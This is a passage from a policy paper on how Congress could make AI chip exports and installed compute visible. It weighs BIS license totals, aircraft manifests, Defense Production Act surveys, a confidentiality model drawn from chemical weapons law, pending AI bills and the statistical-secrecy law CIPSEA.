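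A narrower proposal would help outsiders understand BIS's decisions without opening any files. In June, Michael McCaul proposed an amendment to the House defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), that would make BIS publish the standards its officers use when they review license applications under a presumption of denial. It would also push BIS to publish the letters that impose license requirements on particular companies, or the rules behind them.

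### Public license totals

To help outside groups, Congress could require BIS to publish the number of AI chips it licenses each quarter, by chip type and destination country. It would amend section 1761(h)(1) so that these totals are not confidential. BIS can probably publish some totals now, but it doesn't have to. Public Law 119-34 is a partial precedent, because its confidentiality clause doesn't cover aggregate statistics.

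If Congress told BIS to follow the statisticians' usual rule, BIS would have to withhold most of the figures that outsiders want, because so few companies sell these chips. The approvals that the House committee published covered only Nvidia and AMD, and a total from two sellers always fails the p-percent test. A breakdown by chip type would reveal even more, because only Nvidia makes the H200.

Congress would therefore have to require publication even when a total reveals how many chips one seller may export. The total would show how many chips the seller is licensed to export, not how many it sold, and Nvidia already publishes some of its China revenue. The law could keep buyers and prices secret and delay the publication of each total by two quarters. Announcing the policy in advance would also weaken any property claim like Monsanto's.

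The delay would not matter much to a group estimating the world's stock of chips over several years, but it would make the figures less useful for judging a sale while Congress could still object to it.

### Air manifests

Congress could easily reverse the October 1996 amendment that decided *Panjiva* by changing "vessel manifest" in 19 U.S.C. 1431(c) to "vessel or aircraft manifest". To get data on servers arriving from Mexico, it would also have to add trucks. It should specify that the law covers house waybills as well as master waybills.

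Airlines and importers would have good reason to worry about theft. Each server in the example costs $300,000, and a prompt public list of arrivals could help a thief find a shipment. Delaying publication by two or three months would remove much of that risk, since most shipments would have left the airport by then.

A harder problem is that the new records might not reveal much. The largest buyers of AI servers would probably file certifications to keep their names off them, and outsiders would then see little more than the number and weight of packages. This reform is easy to draft but would help a compute monitor less than publishing license totals would.

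### The Defense Production Act and the 2024 proposal

These changes would all open trade records, but none would provide a count of the chips already installed. The government would have to ask the owners for that count.

The President may already have the power to require companies to provide information about AI compute. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4555, lets the government collect information from companies for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. BIS conducts such surveys, and willfully refusing to answer is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. In 2018 Congress renewed the power only through September 30, 2025, so a new survey would depend on a later extension.

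BIS tried to use section 705 for AI. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to collect reports on powerful AI models and large computing clusters, including each cluster's location and total computing power. BIS ran a pilot survey and proposed a permanent rule on September 11, 2024. Every quarter, American companies would have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations and any cluster of machines, joined by fast networking, that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training. They would also have had to report plans to cross either threshold within six months.

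A company that crossed a threshold would then have received questions from BIS and had 30 days to answer. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to report.

The cluster threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, each of which performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. That is roughly 130 times the November 2026 rule's threshold for renting computing power to Chinese companies. At that precision, a data center with 50,000 H100s would not have had to be reported. Reporting under the proposal would have revealed the largest training sites but would not have produced a national count.

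The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and BIS doesn't appear to have issued a final version. The revocation removed the order to collect the reports but didn't change section 705, so a president could direct BIS to try again.

Opponents would argue that a power meant for studying defense suppliers shouldn't be used to monitor commercial computing permanently. The government could answer that AI has obvious military uses and that the Act expressly covers industry studies. That answer is stronger for an occasional study than for quarterly reports with no end date. Relying on the Act also leaves the policy dependent on the President, as what happened to the 2024 proposal shows.

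If a company asks for confidential treatment, information it supplies under section 705 "shall not be published or disclosed" unless the President finds that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. The clause on pre-1980 export files had nearly the same wording, but BIS couldn't safely rely on the 1981 opinion here, because the opinion was based on debates about that particular law. If CAISI were to receive the reports, the President should make the finding first.

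### A model from chemical weapons law

A new statute would be safer, and Congress has written one for a similar problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare certain chemicals and factories and to accept inspections. American companies must therefore give the government confidential business information. *22 USC 6744*, part of the 1998 law that implements the treaty, bars the public from getting this information through FOIA, but the government may disclose it to the treaty organization and Congress, for law enforcement, or in the national interest. BIS administers many of the reports, so it already has experience with such a system.

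The exception for the treaty organization lets the government send companies' data to its staff in The Hague and to other member countries. According to BIS's *Disclosure of confidential business information*, the US marks all the facility information it provides as "protected", and inspectors must keep secrets for five years after they leave. No treaty requires countries to report AI compute, but a compute law could allow disclosure under a future treaty so that Congress would not have to revisit the whole confidentiality rule.

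Like ECRA, the exception for Congress gives access to a committee's chair or ranking member. But the committee can't release the information unless some other law requires or authorizes it. It can't vote to release the information, as ECRA allows, so a committee would have had a weaker basis for publishing Chinese buyers' names under this law. Congress should decide whether it wants that restriction, which would reassure companies but make it harder to show the public how BIS uses its power.

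The enforcement exception is very broad. It requires the government to disclose the information to other federal agencies for enforcing the chemical weapons law "or any other law". A similar exception for AI chips could allow the Internal Revenue Service to check how quickly a cloud company writes off its servers, or antitrust lawyers to examine its market share. A compute law should list the laws that its exception covers, beginning with export controls. Companies would have less reason to understate their holdings if a report to BIS could not lead to a tax audit.

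The national-interest exception has a safeguard that ECRA lacks. Before releasing confidential information under it, the government must ordinarily give the company 30 days' notice and hold a hearing if the company objects. It must then tell the company its decision at least ten days before the release. Officials may skip the notice for reasons of national security or law enforcement. The procedure would give a data center operator time to go to court, but it would also delay any release that depended on current figures.

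An official who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to five years in prison. The penalty also covers former officials, so an analyst could not safely take the data to a new employer.

Congress couldn't copy this law unchanged, because it has no clear exception for analysis. CAISI does not enforce anything, so it would not qualify as an enforcement agency, and the law has no separate provision for statistics. A compute law would need to explicitly cover both analysis and statistics. Congress should also specify whether BIS may demand a company's own copy of its report, to avoid another dispute like *St. Regis*.

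A useful report could be short. Once or twice a year, each owner above a threshold could report the number and model of its AI chips, the state or region where it keeps them and the share it rents to others. EIA's proposed one-megawatt threshold would reach many more data centers than the 2024 proposal. Congress could have BIS collect the reports and give the Census Bureau a copy to compile totals. The form should tell companies before they answer that both agencies will receive the report.

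The most serious objection is that a central list of AI data centers would attract foreign spies, and perhaps saboteurs. The government can reduce that risk but not remove it. A national count doesn't require street addresses, so BIS could keep locations in a separate file for inspectors.

### Bills about AI models

Three other proposals would regulate the most advanced AI models. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced one of them, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. It would require developers to publish or submit information about models, manage serious risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That summary does not mention counting chips. An audit might reveal how much compute a developer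 uses, but it would not cover cloud companies that own chips and develop no advanced models.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see records of computing power that no trade file contains. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. If Congress wants that regulator to use license files or export declarations, the safest course is to say so in the bill, even though BIS and the Census Bureau are in the same department.

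### The case against weakening CIPSEA

Congress could also let BIS read survey answers that CIPSEA now reserves for statistics. It made an exception to statistical secrecy in 2001, when the USA PATRIOT Act let the Attorney General seek a court order in terrorism investigations for records held by the National Center for Education Statistics. A similar exception for chip smuggling would let investigators check a suspected data center's answers.

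Statistical agencies would object that companies might stop answering or answer untruthfully. The evidence for this is mixed, and most of it comes from households. *Confidentiality Assurances and Response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) reviewed experiments that varied the promises made to respondents, and found that promises of confidentiality improved responses to sensitive questions but otherwise made little difference. The location of AI chips is sensitive for some companies, so the finding supports the agencies' concern.

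A 2019 experiment gives some reason to doubt that people respond less to surveys when they fear how their answers will be used. The Census Bureau sent a test form to about 480,000 homes and included a question about citizenship on half of the forms. The response rate was 51.5% with the question and 52.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, even though many people had expected the question to frighten immigrants. Response did fall in some areas with more noncitizens. The law still protected the answers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if Congress removed that protection.

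Other factors can affect response rates more than secrecy does. When Canada replaced its compulsory long census form with a voluntary survey in 2011, the response rate fell from about 94% to 69%. In the United States, the response rate for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of job openings fell from nearly 60% in early 2020 to about a third by 2024, even though CIPSEA was in force throughout. A legal duty to answer might therefore raise a compute survey's response rate more than a pledge of confidentiality would. But a duty can't guarantee honest answers, and none of this evidence measures whether companies lie when investigators can read their forms.

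Even if the harm to statistics were small, BIS would gain little. Smugglers would probably leave their chips off the form, and BIS can already ask honest companies for their purchase orders. BIS would mainly gain a list of data centers to investigate, and a separate report to BIS could supply that list without changing the promise made to companies that answer statistical surveys.
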